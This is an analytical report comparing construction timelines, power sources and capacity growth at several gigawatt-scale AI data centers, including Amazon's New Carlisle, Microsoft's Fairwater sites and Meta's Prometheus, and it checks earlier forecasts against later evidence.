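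Oracle had more than 96,000 GPUs at Abilene by December 2025. That put deliveries ahead of at least one earlier plan, as Lockwood records an expectation of 64,000 by 2026. *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's Chinese account of Oracle's September call, reports Magouyrk's point that large sites open in phases, so customers receive capacity throughout the build. This makes a site less vulnerable to one late building than it would be if all its capacity were due at once. OpenAI had half of Abilene's chips about two years after land clearing, the time the Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives for building an entire gigawatt site.

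## Amazon's New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater: the pace of established cloud companies

xAI and Crusoe were newcomers to building large AI data centers. Amazon has built data centers for more than 18 years and Microsoft has over 400 of them, but the two companies worked at very different speeds. Amazon probably reached a gigawatt in Indiana a little over two years after it began to clear the land. Microsoft needed thirty months or more to start the first buildings at each of its two flagship AI sites, in Georgia and Wisconsin, and neither site had a gigawatt by mid-2026.

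### Eighteen buildings at New Carlisle

Amazon's campus covers 1,200 acres (about 490 hectares) of former farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns the chips there, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, uses them. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

| Date | Days since construction start | Months | Buildings running | IT power | Computing capacity |
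|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 June 2025 | 500 | 16 | 7 | 398 MW | 300,000 H100e |
| 23 December 2025 | 683 | 22 | 11 | 626 MW | 471,000 H100e |
| 23 March 2026 | 773 | 25 | 16 | 910 MW | 686,000 H100e |
| 19 October 2026 (estimate) | 983 | 32 | 18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |

Multiplying the campus's IT power by 1.2, Epoch AI's factor for hyperscalers, gives 1,092 MW of facility power in March 2026. Each of the first sixteen buildings has about 57 MW of IT power, so the campus passed a gigawatt of facility power when its fifteenth building started.

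These dates are less well supported than Abilene's. Amazon's buildings have no chillers or cooling towers outside, so Epoch AI judges their progress from the roofs, the backup generators and the chimneys on top. It dated the first seven buildings by adding its default 150 days to the completion of their roofs, which were finished by late January 2025. Better evidence came on 17 October 2025, when the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said in an interview that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, a number that fits seven buildings. The first 398 MW therefore took between 16 and 20 months.

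The March 2026 date is also an estimate. Epoch AI assumed that Buildings 12 to 16 would progress as earlier buildings had, which gives Building 16 about 178 days from finished roof to operation. Building 11 may have taken as long as 227 days, and Epoch AI allows about nine months for Buildings 17 and 18. If Building 16 took between 227 days and nine months, it began operating between mid-May and late June 2026. The campus would then have taken 27 or 28 months to reach a gigawatt, about the same as Abilene at best.

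### What Amazon's seven months count

According to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025), which draws heavily on statements by Amazon, construction began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. That is less than half the time given in Epoch AI's record.

Most of the difference comes from the starting date. Amazon held its groundbreaking ceremony on 30 September 2024, 234 days after the first land clearing. Data Center Dynamics reported at the time that construction had been under way "for quite some time". It quoted a county commissioner saying that Amazon "went ahead and started building". Crews had begun before the county formally approved the project, according to Hometown News Now's *Start of Amazon Construction Celebrated*.

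Local television station ABC57's *Governor Holcomb and AWS host official data center groundbreaking ceremony* gives yet another start date for construction, five months before the ceremony. That date fits the state's public announcement of 25 April, recorded in IEDC's *Gov. Holcomb announces Amazon Web Services plans to invest $11B* (2024), better than it fits the satellite images.

The table uses Epoch AI's finishing dates of 23 June 2025 for the first seven buildings and 23 March 2026 for a gigawatt.

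| Clock starts | Months to seven buildings | Months to a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon staff visit the site, by end of May 2023 | 25 | 34 |
| Land clearing, 9 February 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| Public announcement, 25 April 2024 | 14 | 23 |
| Groundbreaking ceremony, 30 September 2024 | 9 | 18 |

Even counting from the ceremony, construction and fit-out took more than seven months. Seven months after the ceremony was the end of April 2025, when the seven roofs had been complete for about three months. Amazon may have been running some equipment in the buildings by then. But in *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*, a New York Times report based on a visit, Weise and Metz wrote only that Amazon had constructed seven buildings by early June. The seven months therefore probably run from the ceremony to finished buildings or a first trial of the equipment, and leave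 out the land clearing and some of the fit-out.

DataCenterNews also describes the campus as "fully operational" in October 2025, when it had 398 MW of IT power, compared with the 1,925 MW that Epoch AI projects for 2028. Amazon planned to double its chips from 500,000 to one million by the end of 2025. If all one million were meant for this campus, Amazon was late, because Epoch AI's record implies that the campus had about 785,000 chips in December and reached a million only in early 2026.

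### Why New Carlisle went up quickly

Electrical Contractor gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time to build a data center's shell in most American markets. Amazon had roofs on seven buildings within a year of clearing the land. To go faster, it hired four general contractors to work at the same time. Weise and Metz report that about 4,000 people were on site in a typical week. A county official described steel going up in one place one day and in another the next.

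The design made it easier to divide the work this way. A building has 57 MW of IT power, a little over half as much as one at Abilene and about a sixth as much as the first one in Wisconsin. Four contractors can each take several small buildings without getting in each other's way, and Amazon can use the early ones while crews finish the rest.

The cooling is simple as well. Air handlers the size of cargo containers pump in outside air, and in hot weather the system cools it with town water. Crews don't have to install the rows of chillers that xAI and Crusoe needed, or pipe liquid coolant to every chip. Air cooling is enough because Amazon's Trainium2 chips are smaller and less powerful than Nvidia's latest, so the heat is less concentrated.

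Amazon designs the Trainium2 through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, so it did not have to compete for Nvidia's chips as xAI and Oracle did. A director at Annapurna told Weise and Metz that more exotic engineering would only have caused delays. At least for peak performance, Epoch AI's figures don't support Amazon's belief that using more of these simple chips gives it more computing for the same electricity. The first seven buildings have about 750 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,200 at Microsoft's two sites. An owner who copied the design to save time would need about 60% more power for the same computing capacity.

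Amazon got that power from the grid by starting early. It was talking to utilities within a few months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, over a year before it cleared any land. A subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP) suggested the New Carlisle site, which already had industrial zoning and access to transmission lines. AWS contributed $114 million to utility upgrades, according to DataCenterNews. Amazon had its first seven buildings 25 to 29 months after the site visits of May 2023. That was much shorter than the average four-year wait for grid power, and Amazon didn't need a fleet of turbines.

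This route depends on a utility that has spare power or can add it. AEP expects its peak demand in Indiana to grow from about 2.8 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 7 gigawatts by around 2030, and Amazon's campus accounts for about half of the increase. The utility plans to meet roughly three quarters of its additional needs with gas. Amazon has therefore left much of the work of building gas plants to AEP, whereas xAI did that work itself.

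The pace also caused trouble for the neighbours. Amazon asked for permission to pump 2.2 million gallons (about 8.3 million litres) of water an hour out of the wet ground for 730 days so that it could lay cables and pipes. Some residents reported that their wells had run dry, and in mid-2025 state officials were investigating whether the pumping was the cause. Others objected to the traffic and to Amazon's plan to build on a small wetland. Weise and Metz report that Amazon agreed to pay $7 million for road improvements and $120,000 for traffic police.

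Epoch AI expects Buildings 19 to 32 to open in March 2028. It based that date on foundations visible in May 2026, but its entry for 3 June describes bare land with no foundations. The last fourteen buildings may therefore open somewhat later.

### Microsoft's two Fairwater sites

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a type of data center designed to train very large AI models. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, describe each site as a pair of buildings. One is an ordinary 48 MW building for storage and general-purpose processors. The other has two storeys, about 800,000 square feet (74,000 square metres) of floor space, and about 300 MW for more than 150,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Microsoft connects the sites by fibre-optic cable so they can work on the same training run.

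The table combines Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

| Site | Date | Months since construction start | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 9 April 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 14 October 2025 | 30 | 321 MW | 388,000 H100e |
| Atlanta | 14 June 2026 | 38 | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |
| Wisconsin | 14 July 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
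| Wisconsin | 16 April 2026 | 33 | 369 MW | 446,000 H100e |
| Wisconsin | 20 February 2027 (estimate) | 43 | 737 MW | 889,000 H100e |
| Wisconsin | 13 May 2028 (projection) | 58 | 2,263 MW | 4,528,000 H100e |

The Atlanta site is in Fayetteville, about 25 miles south of the city, on a campus owned by the developer QTS. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives October 2025 as the start of operation, and city records support that date unusually well. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* reports that Fayetteville issued a certificate of occupancy for the first building in May 2025 and a certificate of completion on 25 September. At the pace of xAI's crews, installing about 2,100 racks would take three or four of the five months between May and October.

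In Wisconsin, Microsoft announced the same start-up in several steps. On 15 April 2026, after neighbours complained about a hum, it wrote in *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026) that equipment had been coming online for several weeks. Chief executive Satya Nadella posted that the site was "going live ahead of schedule", but The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) noted that Microsoft hadn't made clear whether any computing work was running. On 23 June, Microsoft (2026) declared the building fully operational and described April's work as "startup activities". The full 369 MW may therefore have taken 35 months. The building's cooling equipment and generators had looked complete from above since September 2025.

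In its announcement, Microsoft credits nearly 10,000 construction workers for their work over "the past two years", a period that begins roughly with the project's public launch in May 2024. Crews had already been on the site for ten months by then. Data Center Dynamics gives a later start of August 2023, WEDC (the state's development agency) gives September 2023, and WPR (the state's public radio network) gives January 2024. Counting from May 2024 would shorten the measured build time from 33 months to 23, much as using the date of Amazon's ceremony shortened it at New Carlisle.

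### Why Fairwater took so long to start

Microsoft planned a slow first phase in Wisconsin. In 2023, Data Center Dynamics reported that it would be completed in 2026 and operating by the end of that year, about 41 months after land clearing. CommercialSearch's *Microsoft Breaks Ground on $1B Data Center* gives the same schedule. Microsoft beat this original plan by about eight months. In January 2025, the village of Mount Pleasant expected the first phase to be complete that year, which was too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast March 2026 and was off by only a few weeks.

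It isn't clear why Microsoft allowed so much time. In a filing quoted by the Wisconsin Technology Council, it told the state that such projects "usually take 18-24 months to design and construct". Microsoft justified the data center in that filing by citing demand for remote work, cloud storage and games, so it may not have treated the site as urgent. Its agreement with the village didn't require speed either. A village spokesman quoted by WPR called Microsoft "years ahead of schedule" on the spending it had promised.

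Redesign probably accounts for little of the first 33 months. The site plan the village board discussed in September 2023 already had two data center buildings, one 61.5 feet tall and the other 26.5 feet. These fit Fairwater's two-storey building and its lower neighbor, so Microsoft seems to have chosen the basic shape within weeks of starting. The interior must have changed later, since Nvidia did not announce the GB200 until March 2024.

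The new design may have been slow to build even without changes. Microsoft says the second storey created problems with its own weight and with the routes for cables and coolant pipes, but does not estimate how much time these took. Because the building was so large, Microsoft also had no running capacity until almost all the work on it was done.

Microsoft's pause in construction doesn't explain the wait, because it didn't apply to the first phase. In January 2025 the company stopped early work on two neighbouring sites in Mount Pleasant, of 115 and 791 acres, while it reviewed its designs. Construction continued on the 215 acres where the first building stands. Microsoft later restarted some of the paused work and then stopped again. WPR quoted a spokesperson that spring as saying the first phase was "fully on track" for 2026. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and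 Barkin, 2025) estimated that Microsoft had frozen 1.5 gigawatts of its own building projects worldwide, but also stressed that its other projects were continuing.

A change of tenant could matter more in Atlanta. QTS announced its project in August 2022 as a campus for several customers. Bisnow's *QTS' 'Project Excalibur' To Span 7M SF In Fayetteville* describes plans for sixteen buildings, with construction to start in 2023 and finish by 2032. QTS may have cleared the land before it signed Microsoft or knew what kind of building Microsoft wanted. QTS doesn't disclose its customers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the thirty months came before the lease. The second pair of buildings followed the first by eight months, and nothing suggests that Microsoft's pause delayed it.

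Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues blame Microsoft's slowness in Wisconsin on poor execution, and argue that this slowness helped Oracle win the Stargate contract. They compare Wisconsin with Abilene, which began operating about sixteen months after land clearing. The comparison is too harsh on Microsoft, because Abilene started with 103 MW and Wisconsin with 369 MW. Abilene needed about two years to reach a similar size, still nine months less than Wisconsin took. Within 20 months, New Carlisle had slightly more power than Wisconsin's first building.

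### What the pause did to the gigawatt

The pause and redesign delayed the rest of the Wisconsin campus. Microsoft's plans for the 791 acres have included six data center buildings, according to BizTimes' *Microsoft gets approval for third portion of Mount Pleasant data center campus*, and three larger ones, according to minutes from the Village of Mount Pleasant. In January 2026 the village's plan commission approved nine on that land and six more to the north (FOX6's *Mount Pleasant advances Microsoft expansion project with little opposition*). By May, sixteen months after the first pause, crews had regraded the land for the nine-building plan. Epoch AI assumes construction will take two more years from then.

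The second building may also have been delayed, since it probably stands on the 115 acres where Microsoft paused work. Epoch AI's estimate of February 2027 assumes that the second building lags the first by as much as its land clearing did, with no extra time for the pause. Microsoft expects to complete the building in 2028, ten to twenty-two months later. The company may be giving a cautious date, or the date may refer to the end of all work rather than the first chips.

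With both buildings running, the campus would have about 884 MW of facility power, so it needs at least one of the nine new buildings to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI projects that this will take up to 58 months from the first land clearing. Without the sixteen months between the first pause and the new grading, it would still have taken about 42 months. The grid might have caused a similar delay anyway. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues did not expect the power lines for the full 1.5-gigawatt expansion before mid-2027, although the regional grid operator had planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft's demand in 2026.

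### How far eighteen to thirty-six months holds

Friedman's range starts at siting, before land clearing, so the table gives the time from each. It dates siting by the earliest public sign of each project: Amazon's visits in May 2023, QTS's announcement in August 2022 and Microsoft's announcement in March 2023.

| Site | First operation, from clearing | First operation, from siting | Gigawatt, from clearing | Gigawatt, from siting |
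|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 16–20 months | 25–29 months | 25–28 months | 34–37 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 30 months | 38 months | Not reached | Not reached |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 33 months | 37 months | Up to 58 months (projected) | Up to 62 months (projected) |

Friedman's range fits the time to first operation fairly well at these sites, where the first step was between 321 and 398 MW. All three sites took 16 to 33 months from land clearing, and the two Microsoft sites took more than 36 months only when counted from siting. Friedman was describing campuses of 300 to 600 MW, so his range fits the first step of a gigawatt campus better than the full campus.

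Only New Carlisle reached a full gigawatt within 36 months, or very close to it, even counting from Amazon's first visits to the site. Microsoft's Atlanta site has at most 890 MW of facility power, even at Epoch AI's higher factor of 1.4, and Epoch AI projects no further growth for Microsoft there. Amazon had secured a utility early and kept starting new buildings while crews finished the old ones. Microsoft had the land and had begun to prepare it, but then stopped to change the design. An owner who wants a gigawatt within three years would have to settle on a design before clearing the land and keep it, even if better chips appear during the build.

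## Meta's Prometheus: finished tents waiting for power

Like Microsoft in Wisconsin, Meta changed its design partway through building its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio. It switched to large tents, each simple enough for crews to put up in months. Prometheus now has eighteen of them. At the end of August 2026, nearly all looked finished from outside, but only four were running.

### Tents, leased halls and ordinary buildings

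Meta has built data centers in New Albany since 2017. The oldest part of Prometheus is a pair of conventional buildings that Meta began in April 2022, before the AI boom. It later added the tents, as well as halls owned by two data center developers, QTS and Vantage. Prometheus is spread along the full length of a business park, and a special network joins its halls so that they can work on the same training run, as Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* (2026) explains.

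Each tent is a long rectangular hall with an aluminium frame and a pitched roof, covered in waterproof, puncture-proof fabric. Meta calls it a "rapid deployment structure" and has it engineered to withstand hurricanes. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* (2026) puts the floor area at about 125,000 square feet (11,600 square metres). Epoch AI's figures imply about 26 MW of IT power per tent. Each tent has about a quarter of the floor area and power of a building at Abilene.

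The design also reduces the work that remains once the shell is up. The power and cooling equipment comes in prefabricated modules, and Meta leaves out the backup diesel generators that ordinary data centers have. Data Centre Magazine (2026) calls this a calculated trade-off between speed and redundancy. A power cut is easier to accept for AI training than for a service like Instagram, because a training run can resume from its last saved copy.

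Meta has been open about wanting to build quickly. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Prometheus in July 2025 as the world's first AI cluster of more than a gigawatt. He said it was due to come online in 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* (2025). Rachel Peterson, who runs Meta's data centers, wrote on LinkedIn that a cornerstone of the company's AI mission was "the agility of our data centre strategy". Neither statement includes an estimate of how much time Meta expected the tents to save.

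Outside estimates of how much time the tents save vary. Measured AI says a tent takes "months" to build, compared with four years for a traditional building. Cleanview says the tents cut construction time in half, and that the first five buildings at New Albany took two to three years each.

### From 76 MW to a projected gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, last updated on 2 October 2026, dates the growth of the campus as follows:

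| Date | Months since construction start | IT power | Computing capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Observed |
| 14 October 2025 | 42 | 76 MW | 87,000 H100e | Observed |
| 18 January 2026 | 45 | 368 MW | 419,000 H100e | Observed |
| 31 August 2026 | 53 | 471 MW | 536,000 H100e | Observed |
| 30 November 2026 | 56 | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e | Projected |
| 14 July 2027 | 63 | 868 MW | 989,000 H100e | Projected |
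| 1 July 2028 | 75 | 1,022 MW | 1,164,000 H100e | Projected |

"Observed" means that Epoch AI judged from images which buildings were running, then estimated their power. The increase between October and January was probably more gradual than it looks. Epoch AI used a single image to judge that five buildings, none of them tents, were operational, and some may have started weeks earlier.

Prometheus took 42 months to reach first operation, longer than any other site here. Meta cleared that land more than three years before it announced the cluster, so the first buildings are a better guide to its ordinary pace than to how fast it can build in a hurry.

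Even if every projection holds, Prometheus won't reach a gigawatt in 2026. Its 676 MW of IT power would translate to 811 MW of facility power at a factor of 1.2, or 946 MW at 1.4. It would pass a gigawatt as Vantage's three halls open, in January 2027 at the higher factor or July 2027 at the lower one. Epoch AI's dates for those halls may be cautious, since one that it expects in April 2027 already had chillers in January 2026. Meta can still say it kept Zuckerberg's loose promise, because part of the campus was running before 2026 began.

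### The Socrates gas plants

The local utility, AEP Ohio, has said that its transmission lines will need seven to ten years to catch up with demand, according to Data Center Frontier. Meta therefore signed a ten-year agreement for Williams, a pipeline company, to build and run two gas plants beside the tents. One plant, Socrates South, serves six tents near the original buildings, and the other, Socrates North, serves six more about 4.5 miles (7 kilometres) away.

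The two plants are identical, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* (2026). Each has fifteen gas turbines and fifteen piston engines, which can together produce up to 258 MW. The official rating is 200 MW because Williams keeps some units in reserve in case others fail. This spare capacity and the 45 containers of batteries at each plant partly make up for the lack of diesel generators.

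Neither plant connects to the grid, so the tents they serve depend on the plants' engines for power. If crews finish a tent before the engines start, Meta can't use it unless it brings in electricity from somewhere else.

Williams took about as long to build each plant as Crusoe took at Abilene. The state approved Socrates South on 9 June 2025 (Power Magazine's *New 200-MW Gas-Fired Plant in Ohio Will Power Meta Data Center*), and construction began that month. Satellite images showed seven turbines in January 2026 and ten in March. The plant entered service in the last week of July, thirteen to fourteen months after construction began. Williams's chief executive, Chad Zamarin, said it took under 18 months "since commercialization" (AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Williams Companies Inc Earnings Call* (2026)), which presumably means since the contract. xAI installed its rented turbines at Southaven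 far faster.

The slower route resulted in cleaner equipment. Measured AI reports that every unit at Socrates South has catalytic controls. The plant could emit about 239 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is 1.2 tons per megawatt of rated capacity, about a third of the rate for xAI's 27 temporary turbines.

Williams (2025) put its investment in Socrates at $2 billion, including about $400 million for added scope. That is about 8% of Epoch AI's $25.6 billion estimate for the whole campus at 676 MW.

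### What the infrared video showed

Epoch AI had better evidence of which halls were running at New Albany than at Abilene, where satellite images had misled it. On 31 August 2026, RAAD, which supplies drone footage, filmed the southern tents and their power plant with an infrared camera. In infrared, roof vents blowing out warm air from servers appear brighter than the vents of idle halls.

The vents of four southern tents were bright and those of the other two were dark. The video suggested that turbines with a combined capacity of 138.8 MW were running at the power plant. Epoch AI compared the share of tents with bright vents (four of six, or 67%) with the share of the plant's 200 MW rating that appeared to be running (69%).

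The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the plant has more than 200 MW of engines installed and its operator can choose how many to run. At full load, the four tents would need about 134 MW, using the average factor of 1.3. Turbines running at full output could only just supply that, but the tents probably drew less. The vents are stronger evidence because they show that equipment in four halls was giving off heat that day, though they don't show what the chips were computing.

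A lack of generation alone doesn't explain why the two tents were dark, because Williams had declared the plant in service a month earlier and said it was delivering 200 MW to Meta. Meta may still have been installing or testing racks in those halls. One of the two may also have been behind the others in construction, since Epoch AI listed only five of the six southern tents as structurally complete in May.

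### The northern tents

The tents beside Socrates North show more clearly the gap between finishing a building's shell and powering it. Crews had begun clearing land there by 1 June 2025. One tent had its roof by 14 October, 135 days later, and five had roofs by 18 January 2026. Crews had started another group of tents to the east by 12 March, and by 18 May ten of the twelve northern tents had roofs. By 31 August all twelve looked complete.

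Cleanview instead writes in its newsletter that Meta began five tents between April and June of 2026. That must be wrong, since Cleanview's own page on Socrates describes ten tents at the northern site that appeared complete in early May. If the year should be 2025, the date would match Epoch AI's.

None of the northern tents was running at the end of August. Drone video from 19 August showed no turbines operating at Socrates North, only three small diesel generators. On 8 September, all the turbines were in place but still not operating. Epoch AI concluded that the tents were waiting to be connected to their power plants.

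The images can't show whether the racks were already inside. Meta had a good reason to delay installing them, because filling six tents with chips would cost about $5.8 billion at Epoch AI's average cost per megawatt. If it did delay, the tents were finished shells that still needed some fit-out as well as the power plant.

In August, Williams (2026) said the second phase of Socrates was on track for the fourth quarter. In early November, MarketBeat's *What Williams Companies (WMB) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026), an automatically written summary, reported that the company expected to put the second phase into service later that week, ahead of schedule. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Williams Companies Beats Q3 2026 Revenue by 10%, Eyes Upper EBITDA Range* (2026) also reports that Zamarin described Socrates as coming fully online early.

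On 30 November, Epoch AI began listing Prometheus's current capacity as 676 MW in its general listing. This is the figure it had projected for that date, and the listing cites no new images or company statements. Williams's announcements make the projection more likely, but they cover the electricity supply, not the chips. If the northern tents started as gradually as the southern ones, with four of six running a month after the plant opened, the campus would have had about 625 MW in early December, assuming the last two southern tents were running by then. The latest capacity supported by direct evidence is still the 471 MW of 31 August.

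### How much time the tents saved

| Tents | Shells complete by | Power plant in service | Wait for the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern six | 18 May 2026 (five of six) | Late July 2026 | At least 10 weeks |
| First northern six | 31 August 2026 | Early November 2026 (expected) | At least 2 months |
| Second northern six | 31 August 2026 | Second half of 2028 (planned) | At least 22 months |

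In each case the shells were ready before the power. The tents kept shell construction from delaying the opening, but any time they saved beyond that didn't make the opening earlier.

How much time Meta gained by using tents depends on how quickly it could have put up an ordinary building instead. Cleanview says Meta's earlier buildings took two to three years. At that pace, an ordinary building started on the northern site in June 2025 would have opened between June 2027 and June 2028, seven to nineteen months after the Socrates North plant, and the tents avoided that delay. But Crusoe's first building at Abilene took about sixteen months from land clearing to full operation. At that pace, an ordinary building in New Albany would have been ready in October 2026, about a month before the plant, so a tent would have saved no time.

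Starting the power plant earlier would have helped more. Williams began building Socrates North in September 2025, three months after crews started clearing land for the tents, and took about fourteen months. If it had begun in June, the plant could have been running in August 2026, when the shells were already complete. But the state approved the plant only in September, so Williams would also have had to apply earlier.

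The second six northern tents have the longest wait for power. Their plant, Socrates the Younger, was announced in February 2026 and is due to enter service in the second half of 2028, according to Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026). That is at least 29 months after the announcement, much longer than Socrates South took from contract to service. State regulators approved the 250 MW Socrates the Younger in June 2026 (Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant*). Epoch AI calls its July 2028 date for these tents conservative.

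Meta may have found a way to use the six tents sooner. In November 2025, AEP Ohio and a Meta affiliate asked regulators to let a Meta data center draw power from a substation built for a stalled Intel chip factory, as WYSO's *Meta wants to draw power for unused New Albany electrical substation* (2025) reports. According to Measured AI, the terms are up to 250 MW from April 2026 until the end of 2028, over four temporary lines that Meta pays for. That equals the rating of Socrates the Younger, and the supply ends at about the time that plant should be running, so Meta may intend it to power the tents until then.

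With the substation's power, the northern tents could bring the campus to about 830 MW of IT power, roughly a gigawatt of facility power, without the Vantage halls. But the full 250 MW was due five months before Epoch AI found every northern tent idle. Either the temporary lines were late, the racks weren't ready, or Meta is using the power somewhere else.

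## What the builds have in common and where they differ

The time from the start of site work to the first running chips was about three months at Colossus 1 and three and a half years at Prometheus. Of the other five sites, Colossus 2 took about eight months, New Carlisle and Abilene took sixteen months or a little more, and Microsoft's two Fairwater sites took at least thirty months.

All seven sites opened in stages, and none had more than about 400 MW of IT power when it first ran chips. At Abilene, Fairwater Wisconsin and Prometheus, some buildings looked finished for months before any chips ran in them.

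### Seven sites on one clock

Months in the table run from the first visible land clearing or building work. "Est." marks a date that rests on an assumption, such as how long similar buildings took, or that falls somewhere between two pieces of evidence. "Proj." marks a future date. Capacity arrives in large steps, so a site counts as having about 400 MW once it has at least 360 MW.

| Site | Kind of site | Power source | First operation | About 400 MW of IT power | Gigawatt threshold |
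|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Converted warehouses, later a new building | Temporary gas turbines | 8 | 13 | 13–16 (est.) |
| New Carlisle | Greenfield | Grid | 16–20 (est.) | 16–20 (est.) | 25–28 (est.) |
| Stargate Abilene | Bare land with a substation | Grid and a gas plant | 16 | 24–25 (est.) | 27–30 (est.) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Greenfield | Grid | 30 | 38 | Not reached |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Greenfield | Grid | 33 | 33–35 | Not reached; up to 58 (proj.) |
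| Prometheus | Greenfield | Gas plants for the tents | 42 | 45 | Not reached; 57–63 (proj.) |
| Colossus 1 | Converted factory | Temporary gas turbines and grid | 3–4 | Not reached (340 MW) | Not reached |

Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have passed a gigawatt of facility power, and Abilene probably has too. The last column depends on the factor used to convert IT power to facility power. This factor is 1.4 for xAI's sites, 1.2 for Amazon's and Microsoft's, and 1.43 for Abilene, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW of facility power for each building with 103 MW of IT power. The range for Prometheus covers both 1.2 and 1.4.

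Using the average factor of 1.3 for every site would not change the order. Abilene would need its eighth building to reach a gigawatt instead of its seventh, and Prometheus would reach a gigawatt in April 2027. Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle meet the stricter test of a gigawatt of IT power, which needs no conversion. Colossus 2 meets it after at most 21 months and New Carlisle after about 32 months.

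New Carlisle's lead over Abilene is smaller in computing than in power. It had about 400 MW at least four months sooner, but its Amazon chips do less computing per megawatt than Abilene's. Both sites reached 500,000 H100e about two years after land clearing.

### How the forecasts of November 2025 turned out

On 4 November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five of these sites would reach a gigawatt of facility power. The table compares its forecasts with the dates that later evidence implies, using the same conversion factors as before.

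| Site | Forecast | Later evidence | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March to June 2026 (est.) | 2–5 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April to June 2026 (est.) | 2–4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, "borderline" | Not reached, no date | – |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | January to July 2027 (proj.) | 8–14 months |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | September to November 2026 (est.) | 2–4 months |

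Every date slipped, even though the earliest was only two or three months away. At the four sites with a new date, the wait from 4 November was 1.2 to 3.2 times as long as predicted, taking each forecast as mid-month.

Some of this lateness came from Epoch AI's method. Epoch AI defines each milestone as the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached the threshold, so delays are more likely than early finishes. It also relied on schedules in permit applications and on companies' projections, which tend to be optimistic. xAI, for example, was projecting twelve months for Colossus 2.

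Fairwater Atlanta may never reach a gigawatt under its current plan. Its four buildings have 636 MW of IT power, so cooling and electrical losses would have to add 57% to reach a gigawatt, and Epoch AI assumes they add 20% or 40%. In May 2026, Epoch AI saw the shells of two more buildings going up on the campus but didn't know whether Microsoft would be the tenant. If Microsoft takes them and they match the earlier pairs, the site would pass a gigawatt.

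The forecast for the full Fairwater Wisconsin campus has also moved, from September 2027 to Epoch AI's current estimate of May 2028.

These delays weaken the widely shared conclusion that gigawatt-scale data centers can be built in two years or less, which Epoch AI (2025) stated in its November newsletter. Epoch then expected Colossus 2 to take 12 months and New Carlisle 23. Colossus 2 finished well within two years, but New Carlisle took at least 25 months. None of these sites has gone from bare land to a gigawatt in under two years.

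Epoch AI has also revised figures it had labelled as observed. In June 2026, it published data that put Prometheus at 760,000 H100e on 28 May, which made it the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity. Epoch AI now puts the site at 419,000 H100e in mid-May and 536,000 at the end of August. On the newer figures, Prometheus was never the largest. The build times in the table could also be revised, especially where a date depends on how finished a building looked from above.

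### What made the fast sites fast

The two sites that started with an existing building were the first to run chips, by a wide margin. The time needed to build a new shell could explain much of this lead. Meta had a roof on one of its tents 135 days after clearing the land, xAI reportedly built Minihard in about five months, and the first shell at Abilene took six to seven months.

Adding seven months to Colossus 2's schedule would put its first operation at about fifteen months, close to the times at New Carlisle and Abilene, and would have it reach a gigawatt in 20 to 23 months, still faster than either. The warehouse may therefore account for nearly all of xAI's lead at first operation, but only about half of its lead at a gigawatt. Even half may be too much, because crews could have put up later buildings while they fitted out the first.

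The effect of the power source on build time is harder to judge, because sites with on-site generation appear near both ends of the table. xAI installed temporary turbines in months, whereas Meta's tents had to wait for permanent gas plants. Grid-powered sites also varied. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* notes that New Carlisle and Fairwater both rely on the utility grid, but New Carlisle started in about half the time. Windows Report's *Microsoft Announces Fairwater, Its AI Superfactory Located in Atlanta* says the grid at Fairwater is dependable enough that Microsoft doesn't have to rely on costly backup generators. That reduces the equipment needed, but the site still took thirty months.

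The timing of the power supply seems to matter more than its source. In mid-May 2026, Cleanview estimated that xAI had about 1.3 gigawatts of turbines at Southaven, nearly enough for all the power that Epoch AI attributes to Colossus 2 a month later. Cleanview counted 59 turbines, but Rozier reported 46 for May, so the plant may have been smaller than Cleanview estimated. Even so, xAI was adding power as it built its halls. At Prometheus, by contrast, twelve tents looked complete in August while their power plants were still unfinished or, in one case, two years away.

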